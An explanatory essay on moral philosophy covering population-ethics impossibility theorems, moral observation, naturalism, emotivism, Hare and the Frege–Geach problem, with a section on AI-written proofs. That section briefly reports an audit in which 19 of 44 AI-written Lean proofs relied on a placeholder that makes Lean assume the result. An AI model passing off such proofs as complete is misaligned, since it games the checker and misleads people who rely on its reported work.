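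Each assumption looks harmless, but most people find the conclusion very hard to believe. The argument proves that they cannot consistently accept all three assumptions and reject the conclusion. However, the proof depends on the exact wording of the assumptions. Parfit claimed only that adding the extra people does not make things worse. This is weaker than "at least as good" because it allows that the two populations can't be precisely compared. It still follows that 20 people at 8 are not worse than 10 at 10, but we can no longer combine the results of successive rounds. If 40 at 6 are not worse than 20 at 8, and 20 at 8 are not worse than 10 at 10, the 40 might still be worse than the 10.

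A more drastic way out is to judge populations by their average welfare. Adding the people on the island lowers the average from 10 to 7, so on this view it makes things worse, and the argument fails at its first step. But adding 100 people at welfare 4 to the original 10 would lower the average to about 4.5, while adding one person in torment at welfare −10 would lower it only to about 8.2. The average view therefore favours adding the tormented person over adding 100 people who would be glad to be alive. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) recounts that the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named results of this kind the "sadistic conclusion".

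### Arrhenius's theorems

Arrhenius proved a series of theorems to show that no theory can avoid all such results. According to one he published in 2000, any theory must accept at least one of six unattractive conclusions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) states several of them in plain words. The six include the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, and the claim that one population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is less happy.

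In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives short proofs of all six of Arrhenius's main theorems. The simplest proof has two premises. The first is that if two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one with higher welfare is better. The second is that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a slight drop in everyone's welfare, such as the amount someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate. If we start with excellent lives and apply the second premise repeatedly, we reach the Repugnant Conclusion.

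Someone who dislikes the conclusion can simply deny that numbers make up for such drops. Arrhenius therefore preferred his sixth theorem, which keeps the premise about equal populations but replaces the one about numbers with three claims that are harder to deny:

- There is some number of abominable lives such that adding them to a population is no better than adding any number of lives worth living.
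- A slight gain for one well-off person does not matter more than bringing a large enough number of worse-off people up to almost the same level.
- A slight gain for one person does not matter more than raising a large enough number of people from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.

Thomas derives something worse than the Repugnant Conclusion from these premises. For any number of miserable lives, however miserable, there is some existing population to which it would be better to add those lives, together with enough lives barely worth living, than to add any number of excellent lives. Arrhenius had claimed a slightly stronger result, in which the existing population does not depend on how many miserable lives there are or how bad they are. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof and repaired it by weakening the conclusion.

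The theorems also assume that a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life down to a terrible one. Thomas notes a tension between requiring the steps to be finite in number and requiring each to be slight, and he and Erik Carlson have since shown that the assumption can be denied. Roger Crisp's story of Haydn and the oyster suggests why someone might deny it. A soul awaiting birth can choose to live as the composer Joseph Haydn or as an oyster that has mild, pleasant sensations and lives as long as the soul likes. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but many people think that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

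To turn this into a theory, suppose that lives contain higher goods, such as love and autonomy, and lower goods, such as mild pleasure. Any gain in total higher goods outweighs any loss of lower ones, and slight differences in welfare involve lower goods only. Then no series of slight steps leads from Haydn's life to the oyster's. This theory satisfies every premise of the sixth theorem without implying the repugnant result. Its drawback is that it ranks a tiny gain in autonomy for one person above any amount of mild pleasure for everyone else. A later version of the theorems also brings the problem back. Its premises concern a slightly higher risk that one person loses welfare, rather than a slight loss for certain, so they don't require a path of small steps between the two kinds of life.

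None of these theorems determines which principle to give up. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by their total welfare, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers give up transitivity instead. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes Parfit's problem in Isabelle/HOL and explores weakening transitivity without abandoning it, though not every way of weakening it works. The economist Dean Spears and his co-author Mark Budolfson prove that any ranking of populations that meets one of two very basic conditions implies some instance of the Repugnant Conclusion. They infer that avoiding it cannot be a reason to prefer one ranking to another. All of these responses are consistent with the theorems, so choosing between them takes reasoning other than proof.

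Still, the theorems produce some moral knowledge. Someone who believed all the premises and rejected the conclusion learns from the proof that at least one of her moral beliefs is false. People who disagree about nearly everything else in population ethics can agree on this, because they only have to check the proof.

### Proofs written by AI systems

Proofs of this kind seem a promising task for language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Checking a proof is easier than judging most philosophy, and language models already do original work in mathematics. For example, *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports that AI systems supplied key ideas and proofs for five new results in Banach space theory, a branch of mathematical analysis. Humans then verified and refined the work.

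The results in moral philosophy are much weaker so far. The forum post *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* describes a quick test in which its writer asked Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions. The first proof was meant to show that we cannot escape Arrhenius's result by being uncertain which moral theory is true. The writer found this mildly interesting but obvious. The second was meant to show that any theory that aims both to maximise welfare and to reduce individuals' most serious complaints must either violate transitivity or reduce to a single scale. The writer found that this proof relied entirely on the definition of reducing complaints and that welfare played no part. The third gave five principles for a well-behaved AI agent and showed that no agent could satisfy them all. It was a trivial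 special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970, about a conflict between individual liberty and the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall.

The writer had not carefully checked the proofs, and a reader found further faults. In the proof about moral uncertainty, Claude had included an axiom called "Agreement" but never used it. Claude then conceded that the axiom played almost no role, tried to defend it, and finally admitted that the result held without it. Another axiom applied only to populations that differ "by at most some fixed bounded amount", a condition the reader thought any two populations would meet. That axiom also contained an "e.g.", which does not belong in a formal axiom.

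A proof assistant would have caught some of these errors. It would have rejected an axiom containing "e.g.", and it lets users trace which axioms a proof depends on. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) traces these dependencies for Gödel's ontological argument, an attempted proof of the existence of God. The paper developed parts of its formal version with Claude and checked every theorem in two proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Lean. But as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out, Lean checks whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions, not what the statement means. Even that check needs supervision. One audit of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had processed rejected 19 because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. A proof assistant also would not have flagged that Claude's third proof was a special case of Sen's theorem, or that its second relied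 on a contrived definition.

One quick test is weak evidence of what better models could do with more time. The reader who found the faults suspected that Claude had not been given time to reason at length, but doubted that this would have helped much, having found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy. Models do seem to be improving at the related task of judging philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models on this task and finds that a company's newer models usually do better than its older ones.

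Philosophers have also tried using AI to write moral and political philosophy in ordinary prose. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors. The journal has since decided to prohibit AI-authored work, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The *AI Philosophy Competition* invites essays written primarily by AI on any philosophical topic, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. A panel of philosophers will judge the entries, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January.

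## Can observation test a moral claim?

Scientists seldom prove a theory, but they can test it by comparing its predictions with what they observe. If Paul could test his principle about preventing killings this way, he would not need to derive it from premises that Nora already accepts.

### Testing a principle against a case

People seem to test moral principles against imagined cases. *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977), starts with the principle that, given a choice between five people living and one person living, one should always choose the five. In the first case, a doctor can use all her resources to save one badly injured patient, or let him die and save five others. She seems right to save the five, which fits the principle. In the second case, five patients each need a different organ, and the doctor can save them only by cutting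 up a healthy man who is in the hospital for routine tests. According to the principle, she should do it, but nearly everyone thinks that she must not.

This instruction follows from the principle only with the help of factual premises, for example that the transplants would work. Someone who wants to keep the principle can therefore reject one of the premises, perhaps by arguing that patients would soon avoid hospitals and more people would die in the end. Scientists do the same. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another unknown planet, but there wasn't one. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit, which Newton's could not. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists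 can test hypotheses only in groups. A failed prediction shows that at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but not which one.

In a thought experiment, we can stipulate that the factual premises are true. Suppose the transplants are certain to work and nobody will ever find out. Then we must reject either the principle or the verdict about the man in Room 306. Some utilitarians reject the verdict, because they think our feelings developed for ordinary life, where secretly killing a patient doesn't save anybody. Whether this is justified depends on whether the verdict counts as data, as the sighting of Neptune did.

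### The proton and the cat

Harman thinks moral observation differs in an important way from scientific observation. In his best-known example, a passer-by turns a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. She sees at once that this is wrong, without having to work it out. Her moral views influence what she sees, but Harman does not object to that, because all observation depends on what the observer already believes. Someone who did not know what petrol or a cat was could not see that the children were burning a cat.

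He compares her with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." His training partly explains this thought, but so does the proton, which caused the trail. If his training were enough to explain the thought, the thought would be no evidence that a proton was there. The passer-by's psychology does seem to be enough to explain her verdict. She saw the children burn the cat, and her upbringing has disposed her to condemn such things. Adding that burning cats really is wrong doesn't seem to improve this explanation. Harman therefore argues that her verdict is evidence about her and not about morality.

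Gilbert Harman considers whether children who burn a cat might do it precisely because it is wrong, which would make its wrongness part of the explanation. He answers that they are moved by their belief that it is wrong, and that this belief would move them just as much if it were false. He also does not think ethics can get its support indirectly, as mathematics does. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they see, and they never seem to need moral principles for this.

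Harman's argument assumes that an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis helps to explain it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a counterexample. If Smith stays out in the sun too long today, that is evidence that he will have sunburn tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn does not explain what he does today. Similarly, the cruelty of the children who burn the cat might be evidence that their act is wrong even if its wrongness explains nothing. But we trust the inference about Smith because people have often observed both long days in the sun and the burns that followed. We could check in the same way that cruelty and wrongness go together only if we could observe wrongness. Harman accepts that someone who already believes that causing needless suffering is wrong can treat the sight of the burning cat as evidence of wrongdoing, and doubts only that the sight supports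 the principle itself.

Harman did not conclude that there are no moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain what we observe about a particular American, but we have evidence for them because they are made up of facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might be made up of other facts in the same way. Much later, in *Moral relativism is moral realism*, he classed his own relativism as a kind of realism, on which moralities are real in a similar way to languages.

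### What Hitler's depravity explains

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that people often use moral facts to explain other facts, an argument set out in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*. One of his examples is that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Sturgeon tests such explanations by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. If Hitler's depravity were irrelevant to his orders, he would have given them even without it. But without it, he would have lacked the racism and paranoia that led to the orders, so he would not have given them, and we would not have judged him depraved.

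The cat example passes the same test. If the children had not been doing wrong, they would have been doing something else, perhaps washing the cat, and the passer-by would not have condemned them. The example would fail if she hated children and assumed that any child having fun was up to no good. She would then have condemned them whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of their act would play no part in explaining her verdict.

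Harman may have had a different test in mind, in which we suppose that Hitler was not depraved and the children's act was not wrong, but everything else about them stays the same. People would then make exactly the judgements they make now. Sturgeon accepts this, but points out that the physicist is in the same position. If his theory were badly mistaken and trails like this one had nothing to do with protons, he would still have thought he saw a proton when he looked at the trail. If we trust both background theories, the proton and the wrongness both help to explain the observations, but if we trust neither, we end up with scepticism about protons as well as about morality.

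Sturgeon must therefore assume that our moral outlook is roughly right, because we use that outlook to judge what would have had to be different for the children's act not to be wrong. In *Moral Explanations Defended*, Sturgeon (2006) concedes that moral explanations will not persuade a thorough moral sceptic, just as explanations that appeal to God will not persuade a convinced atheist. Harman also has to make an assumption, since he must trust physics while he suspends his trust in morality, and the comparison between the proton and the cat does not by itself give him a reason to treat them differently.

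Sturgeon seems to be right about this, but his test is too easy to pass to help Nora and Paul. Nora thinks executions are wrong because they kill a prisoner on purpose. By her standards, if the punishment had not been wrong, it would not have involved killing him on purpose, and she would not have condemned it. So if her outlook is right, the wrongness of executions helps explain her verdict. But if Paul's outlook is right, their permissibility helps explain his verdict in the same way. Observation can help physicists decide between rival theories. Protons and electrons curve in opposite directions in a magnetic field, so if one physicist expects a proton and another expects an electron, the direction of the trail will be evidence for one of them. Nora and Paul, however, would expect to see the same things in an execution chamber.

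### Could wrongness be a by-product?

Harman answered in 1986 that passing Sturgeon's test does not show that wrongness influences anyone's judgement. If a train's shadow had not reached the platform, the passengers would not have boarded, but the shadow did not cause them to board. Wrongness might likewise be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has causes but no effects of its own.

Other critics, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, supported this by pointing out that moral facts depend on other facts. Suppose injustice seems to have caused a revolution. Other facts made the society unjust, such as how it distributed land and food. Those facts seem enough to explain the revolution, which leaves nothing for the injustice to explain.

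Sturgeon replies that an argument of this form would also rule out explanations that nobody wants to give up. Many philosophers think that pain depends on the state of the body in the same way, and that the bodily state is enough to make a person wince, but almost none of them conclude that people never wince from pain. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use a simpler example, a pigeon that pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's crimson color is enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be odd to infer that the dot's being red is irrelevant.

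Warren Quinn thought that ethics was different from these cases. Someone who says that a man winced from pain usually doesn't know what was happening in his brain, but someone who says that a society is unjust can usually list what makes it unjust, and can then use the list to explain the revolution without mentioning injustice. Sturgeon replies that these lists tend to contain further moral terms. People think that the children's act is wrong because it is pointless cruelty to an innocent victim, but "pointless" means roughly that nothing could justify it, and "innocent" means that the victim did nothing to deserve it. Robert Audi suggested explaining a revolution by land seizures, arbitrary curfews and police brutality, understood simply as soldiers occupying farmland, clearing the streets at night and clubbing people who were not protesting. Sturgeon points out that soldiers might occupy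 farmland to carry out a just land reform, so the list, understood this way, doesn't guarantee that the society is unjust.

A different suggestion is that only people's beliefs about morality explain what happens. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, reports Brian Leiter's objection that the perception of honesty creates trust, rather than honesty itself. A good con man wins people's trust too. But we can also ask why people have these beliefs. Cline notes that people plausibly thought there was racial oppression in apartheid South Africa because there was. The oppression and the belief in it can both help explain the protests that followed.

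### Goodness as a natural property

Ethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which people can investigate by observation. If injustice is a natural property of societies, the idea that it causes revolutions is no more mysterious than the idea that poverty does. Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and David Brink developed a version of this view called Cornell realism, after the university where all three taught or studied.

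In 1988 Boyd proposed that moral goodness is a natural property, consisting of a cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unify it. These goods satisfy important human needs, and include friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. In the right conditions they support each other, and mutual respect and democratic government help to keep them together. On his view, we learn what belongs in the cluster from experience. For example, nobody could have known how well people can govern themselves until some societies let them try.

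Cornell realists such as Brink, whom Cline quotes, hold that natural facts constitute moral facts even if no natural terms define moral ones such as "good". Many philosophers say the same about pain, which could be one kind of physical state in humans and another in octopuses. Other naturalists are bolder and identify goodness with a single property that we can already name, such as pleasure.

In 1903, G. E. Moore tried to refute the claim that goodness is a natural property, such as pleasantness, with what is now called the open question argument. We can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, and people do wonder whether a sadist's pleasure has any value. If "good" meant "pleasant", only someone who didn't understand the words would wonder about this, just as only such a person would wonder whether a triangle has three sides. Moore thought that the question stays open for every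 natural property. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, adds that the argument does not rule out that all and only pleasures are good. It implies that this would be a substantive discovery about pleasures or good things, not a consequence of what the words mean.

Harman raises two difficulties for Moore. First, Moore needs the question to be open for every natural property, including ones nobody has yet proposed, and he cannot just assume this. Second, a similar argument would show that water is not H2O. Someone who knows no chemistry can sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. In the same way, "good" and some naturalistic description could differ in meaning and still refer to the same property.

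This reply allows that we could discover what goodness is but doesn't say how. Chemists could find out what water is by analysing samples that everyone agreed were water. Nora and Paul don't agree on the samples, because Paul counts some executions as just and Nora counts none. Naturalists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology suggests, that if moral facts are extremely complex empirical facts, moral disagreements could persist for the same reason as disagreements about complex scientific questions. But scientists usually agree on at least some of what would count as evidence.

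### Moral Twin Earth

The comparison with water depends on a view of how words refer to things, which Hilary Putnam illustrated with a story in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ. Putnam held that people on Twin Earth refer to XYZ when they say "water", because XYZ is the liquid they have always used the word for. If a visitor from Earth says that a glass of XYZ "is not water" and her host says that it "is water", they are both right, because they are using the same word for different substances.

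Boyd gave a similar account of moral words. On his view, "good" refers to the property that causally regulates how people use the word, meaning that what they call good tends over time to match that property more closely. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons changed Putnam's story to test this account. Suppose that on Earth the property of having the best consequences regulates the word "right". People on Moral Twin Earth feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily, and the property that regulates their word "right" is conformity to certain duties, whatever the consequences. They use the word as we do, to decide what to do and to criticise one another.

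Suppose a doctor from Earth says it is right to cut up the man in Room 306, and a doctor from Moral Twin Earth says it is not. Boyd's account implies that both could be speaking truly, because they use "right" to refer to different properties. But most people think the doctors disagree, as Nora and Paul do, rather than mean different things by "right". Horgan and Timmons concluded that moral words do not refer to natural properties in the way that "water" refers to H2O.

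Brink answered in 2001 that speakers on both planets intend "right" to refer to whatever properties of actions justify those actions to other people. The doctors then disagree about the same property, and at least one of them is mistaken. But this makes the property harder to find by observation, because we would need to know what counts as justifying an action to other people before we could investigate which natural property does so, and that seems to be a moral question.

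In 2016, Janice Dowell objected to the evidence that Horgan and Timmons rely on. She argued that competent English speakers are good judges of what English words apply to, but have no special insight into the language of an imaginary planet. This is a good reason not to put much weight on the story. However, naturalists who accept Boyd's account face a similar problem on Earth. If different properties regulated the word "wrong" in Nora's community and in Paul's, the account seems to imply that Nora and Paul do not really disagree. But English speakers are competent to judge that they do. Boyd could reply that all English speakers share one history of using the word, but he would then need to show that a single property has regulated its use throughout that history.

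### Seeing that an act is cruel

Naturalists usually think that we infer moral facts from what we observe, as we infer the existence of protons. Other philosophers think that we can perceive at least some moral facts directly, though, as Sayre-McCord notes, virtually no one thinks that value itself is visible or has a smell. Such perception would be more like a chess master's trained ability to see at a glance that a king is in danger, when a beginner looking at the same board sees only where the pieces are. Perhaps a passer-by can see in the same way, without any reasoning, that some children are being cruel.

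The main objection is that the moral part of what the passer-by sees comes from her rather than the scene. In early modern Paris, crowds gathered at midsummer and enjoyed watching cats burn. They saw what she sees, or very nearly, but it didn't strike them as wrong. Defenders of moral perception can answer that the crowds' perception was poorly trained, like a chess beginner's. But although we can check a chess master's judgement by playing the game out, we can check the passer-by's only against other moral judgements.

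Cruelty seems easier to see than wrongness because "cruel" is a more descriptive word than "wrong". Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "honest" thick because they seem to both describe and evaluate. They call words like "good" and "wrong" thin because they only evaluate. An observer can see that children are enjoying an animal's pain, and that is most of what makes them cruel.

It is less clear that this would be a moral observation. Pekka Väyrynen argues that thick words such as "cruel" do not have evaluation as part of their meaning. People who call an act cruel convey that it is bad, but only because they can expect their listeners to share that attitude. If so, a Parisian spectator could agree that burning cats was cruel without being committed to thinking it bad. Cline, who assumes Väyrynen's controversial view without defending it in full, argues that it also weakens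 Cornell realism. The most convincing moral explanations use thick words, as in "racial oppression caused political instability". If "oppression" isn't evaluative in meaning, this explanation is true but gives no support for properties beyond those that descriptive words refer to. Cornell realists would have to rely on explanations that use thin words, such as "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize", which are much less convincing.

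If "cruel" contains an evaluation, people who reject the evaluation can refuse to use the word. The United States Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Furman v. Georgia*, two Supreme Court justices concluded that this rules out the death penalty altogether, and four others dissented. They disagreed partly about the proper role of judges, but not about what happens in an execution.

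### A science of well-being

The American writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris made the most ambitious recent case that observation can test moral claims in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). He argues that moral questions are about the well-being of conscious creatures, and that this well-being depends on facts about the world and their brains, so we can in principle use science to learn how to improve it. He asks his readers to imagine a world in which everyone suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. If anything is bad, he says, that world is, so any change that relieves the suffering is an improvement.

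Research on well-being is relevant to many moral questions, but critics have pointed out that no experiment shows that well-being is the only thing that matters. Sayre-McCord raises the same problem for everyone who identifies value with something measurable. Scientists can discover what gives people pleasure or satisfies their preferences, but we would still need to know that value consists in one and not the other.

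Harris replies that medicine has the same gap. No experiment proves that people ought to care about health, yet nobody thinks this makes medicine unscientific. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that a science prove its own goals. But the comparison still fails, because people in moral disputes often disagree about the goals themselves, or about whose well-being should come first. Patients nearly always want to be healthy, so doctors seldom have to argue about whether health is worth pursuing.

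The example of universal misery does not help with these disputes, because nobody has to lose anything when we move away from it. Harman described the difficulty when he discussed how far facts about people's interests can settle what is good. A heavy, waterproof watch is better for diving, and a light, elegant one is better for social occasions. Once we say which interest we have in mind, which watch is better is a factual question. In Room 306, however, the interests of the five patients conflict with those of the healthy man, so the doctor could measure the well-being of all six exactly and still not know what she ought to do, taking all their interests into account.

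## What is in dispute if moral judgements do not describe shared facts?

Nora and Paul agree about what executions do, and they have found no proof or observation that shows which of them is right. Non-cognitivists can explain this by saying that "wrong" doesn't describe anything about executions, so there is nothing to prove or observe. But then non-cognitivists must explain what Nora and Paul are arguing about. Relativists must explain this too, because they think what makes a moral judgement true can vary between the people arguing.

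### Ayer's emotivism

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer defended emotivism, a bold form of non-cognitivism. He believed that a claim that isn't true by definition has literal meaning only if experience can count for or against it, and he thought moral claims failed this test. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he considers the sentence "You acted wrongly in stealing that money". The speaker states only that you stole the money. She uses "wrongly" to express disapproval, as she might use a tone of horror, and adds no further fact about the theft. If she writes "Stealing money is wrong", she states no fact at all, and might as well have written "Stealing money!!"

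Ayer thought that moral judgements express feelings rather than report them. A man who yawns may show that he is bored without saying so. If he says "I am bored", he makes a claim, which is false if he isn't. On Ayer's view, if Nora says that executions are wrong and Paul answers "You don't really mind them", he isn't contradicting her, because she made no claim about her feelings. A computer without feelings could print her sentence, but on this view it would not be making a moral judgement.

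It follows that when Paul says executions are permissible, he cannot be contradicting Nora either. G. E. Moore thought it obvious that people dispute about values, for instance about whether thrift is a virtue. Ayer replied that they never do. When people seem to argue about values, he said, they are really arguing about facts, such as somebody's motives or the results of his action. They hope that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to feel as they do, and he usually does, because opponents tend to have had the same moral education. If he accepts all the facts and still disagrees, they give up arguing and call his moral sense distorted, which Ayer considered mere abuse.

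Ayer accepted that people can argue about whether their moral judgements are consistent. If Nora and Paul both condemn every killing of a certain kind, Nora can argue that executions are killings of that kind. But Ayer thought nobody could argue about the principles themselves, and he challenged his readers to invent an argument about values that was not really about logic or fact.

The case of the surgeon and the healthy man in Room 306 seems to meet this challenge. Many people give up the principle that one should always save the greater number when they hear about him. They have learned no new fact about the world, and they have rejected a principle rather than applied one. Ayer could answer that the argument only concerns logic, because it shows that nobody can consistently keep both the principle and the verdict about the surgeon. But if both are just feelings, it is unclear why holding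 both would be inconsistent, since having mixed feelings isn't a logical mistake.

### Stevenson's two kinds of disagreement

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson agreed with Ayer that moral language is emotive, but thought Moore was right that people dispute about values. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), he distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude. Suppose that two friends want to spend the evening together, but one wants to go to the cinema and the other wants to hear a symphony. Neither has said anything false, but they still disagree, because they cannot both get what they want and each is trying to change the other's mind.

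Stevenson thought moral disagreements were like this because people use moral judgements mainly to influence each other. He gives the example of a munitions maker who says war is good. If the man meant only that he approved of war, people would believe him at once and he would have no reason to get excited. If he meant that most people approved of it, he would have to back down on learning that they didn't. But he might instead insist more strongly, because he would have more minds to change. Stevenson also thought this explained why Moore's question stays open. However much someone knows about a thing, she can still ask whether it is good, because she is asking others to influence her attitude to it.

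Facts still matter, because what people want depends partly on what they believe. The friend who prefers the cinema might mention that a Greta Garbo film is showing, and the other might reply that Toscanini is conducting. But Stevenson denied that such facts are evidence for a moral judgement. If someone says "Close the door" and adds "We'll catch cold", she is giving a reason to close the door rather than evidence that a command is true.

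On Stevenson's view, a moral dispute ends when the parties' attitudes agree, whether or not their beliefs do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes his later example of a union and a company arguing over wages. They disagree in attitude about whether wages should go up, and probably also in belief about the cost of living and the company's profits. Their moral dispute continues if they agree on every figure but the union still wants a rise that the company opposes, and it ends if they come to favour the same wage, even if they still disagree about the figures.

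Sometimes facts cannot produce agreement. A sympathetic man and a cold one might know all the consequences of paying the unemployed and still disagree about whether the state should do it. Stevenson held that no rational method could settle their dispute. The sympathetic man could still describe the suffering of the poor movingly enough to make the other care, and Stevenson saw nothing shameful in this. Yale later refused him tenure, apparently because his book *Ethics and Language* (1944) had concluded that reason may be unable to settle some moral disputes.

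Stevenson describes Nora and Paul better than Ayer does, since they plainly disagree and each wants the other to change. But Paul could also end their disagreement in attitude by hypnotising Nora into supporting executions, which would give her no reason to support them. Stevenson could say that he disapproves of hypnosis, but this would be one more attitude. Nothing in his account of what moral judgements mean makes giving reasons a better way to end a dispute than hypnosis.

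### Hare's prescriptions

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that emotivists had confused telling someone to do something with getting him to do it. An officer who orders a soldier to halt has given an order even if the soldier keeps walking. Orders can also be logically related. Anyone who says "Take all the boxes to the station" and accepts that this is one of the boxes is committed to "Take this one to the station". Hare therefore hoped to keep the emotivists' view that moral judgements do not describe moral facts while giving reason a larger role in moral argument.

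According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare's theory rests on two features of moral judgements. First, they are prescriptive. Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something thereby tells herself to do it. The usual objection is that people often fail to do what they admit they ought to. Hare first replied that they may be psychologically unable to do it, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. Second, moral judgements are universalisable, meaning that anyone who makes one must judge every relevantly similar case the same way, regardless of who is involved. The principle behind the judgement can still be detailed. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "Always tell the truth", though it covers fewer cases.

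In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare applied this to a man who wants to imprison his debtor, as the law allows, and who owes money himself. The man can say "I will put him in prison" without difficulty, but if he says "I ought to put him in prison", he must accept that his own creditor ought to do the same to him, which he probably can't do. The argument applies even if he has no debts, because his judgement also covers the imaginary case in which he is the debtor.

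A dispute can therefore end when one person cannot accept her own judgement from everyone's position. But Hare admitted that this argument does not work against a "fanatic", such as a man so convinced that debtors deserve to suffer that he would willingly go to prison himself. Nora and Paul are not fanatics in the ordinary sense, but they can both pass the test. Paul may sincerely want the state to execute him if he ever commits murder, and Nora may sincerely want it to spare anyone who murders her.

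Hare later tried to rule out the fanatic. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that anyone who judges for all positions must give equal weight to the preferences of everybody affected, as if they were all her own. A moral ideal then counts as another preference, whose weight depends only on how many people hold it and how strongly. This is a kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. Nora and Paul could then settle their dispute, at least in principle, by finding out how strongly prisoners, potential victims and everyone else prefer each policy.

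But Nora does not think her objection to killing prisoners is one preference to be weighed against others, and it is hard to believe she misunderstands "ought" if she says so. Hare seems to have got his result by building a contested moral view into the logic of moral words. Even then, he allowed that a person could avoid the result by refusing to make moral judgements.

### The Frege–Geach problem

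Ayer, Stevenson and Hare all explained moral words by what people do when they make a moral judgement. But people also use these words without making one. The British philosopher Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, pointed out that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. He credited the point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call the resulting difficulty the Frege–Geach problem. Geach's own example, which Meacham (2023) quotes, was about tormenting a cat, but philosophers now usually discuss a version about lying:

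1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

This argument looks plainly valid. It has the form "A; if A, then B; therefore B", which works only if A means the same thing both times. Suppose Tom has gone to the bank to cash a cheque, and someone thinking of the river bank says that if he has gone to the bank, his feet are wet. It does not follow that Tom's feet are wet.

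If emotivists are right, the argument about lying seems to fail in the same way. According to Ayer, someone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of lying. But someone can assert the second line without disapproving of lying. She might think that lying is fine and still accept that if it were wrong, it would be wrong to get a child to do it. So "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval in the second line, and "If lying!!, then getting your little brother to lie!!" makes no sense. Emotivists also can't appeal to the usual definition of validity, because it is stated in terms of truth and they deny that these sentences are true or false.

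Hare faced the same objection. He held that to call something good is to commend it, and according to *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), he took this to be about the meaning of "good", not merely about how people use the word. But a shopper who says "If this melon is good, I'll buy it" has not commended the melon. Hare replied in 1970 that a sentence like the second line works as a kind of rule, which allows anyone who holds that lying is wrong to draw the conclusion about the little brother. This seems a fair description of how people use such sentences, but it does not explain why someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion contradicts herself, rather than merely failing to apply the rule.

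### Gibbard's facts and plans

The American philosopher Allan Gibbard gave an influential answer in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) and *Thinking How to Live* (2003). Someone who believes that it is raining rules out every way the world might be in which it is dry. Gibbard proposed that someone who makes a moral judgement also rules things out, including ways of planning how to live.

Someone who had made up her mind about everything would have an opinion on every question of fact and a plan for every situation anyone could be in, including Caesar's at the Rubicon. Her views would combine a complete description of the world with a complete plan. Real people are never so decided, but each of their judgements allows some such combinations and rules out others. Gibbard identifies the content of a judgement with the combinations it allows.

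To apply this to the argument about lying, suppose that to think an act wrong is to plan to avoid it. (Gibbard's own account of "wrong" is more complicated and involves guilt and anger.) The facts make no difference to this example, so we can sort all the combinations by what their plans do with the two acts:

| Lying | Getting your little brother to lie | Compatible with line 1? | Compatible with line 2? |
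|---|---|---|---|
| ruled out | ruled out | yes | yes |
| ruled out | permitted | yes | no |
| permitted | ruled out | no | yes |
| permitted | permitted | no | yes |

Only combinations whose plans rule out both lying and getting a child to lie are compatible with both premises, and all of these are compatible with the conclusion. Someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion therefore has no way left to make up her mind about everything. The same is true of someone with contradictory beliefs. "Lying is wrong" also has the same content throughout the argument, namely the combinations in the top two rows. Someone who asserts the first line accepts that content, while someone who asserts the second excludes only combinations whose plans rule out lying but not getting a child to lie.

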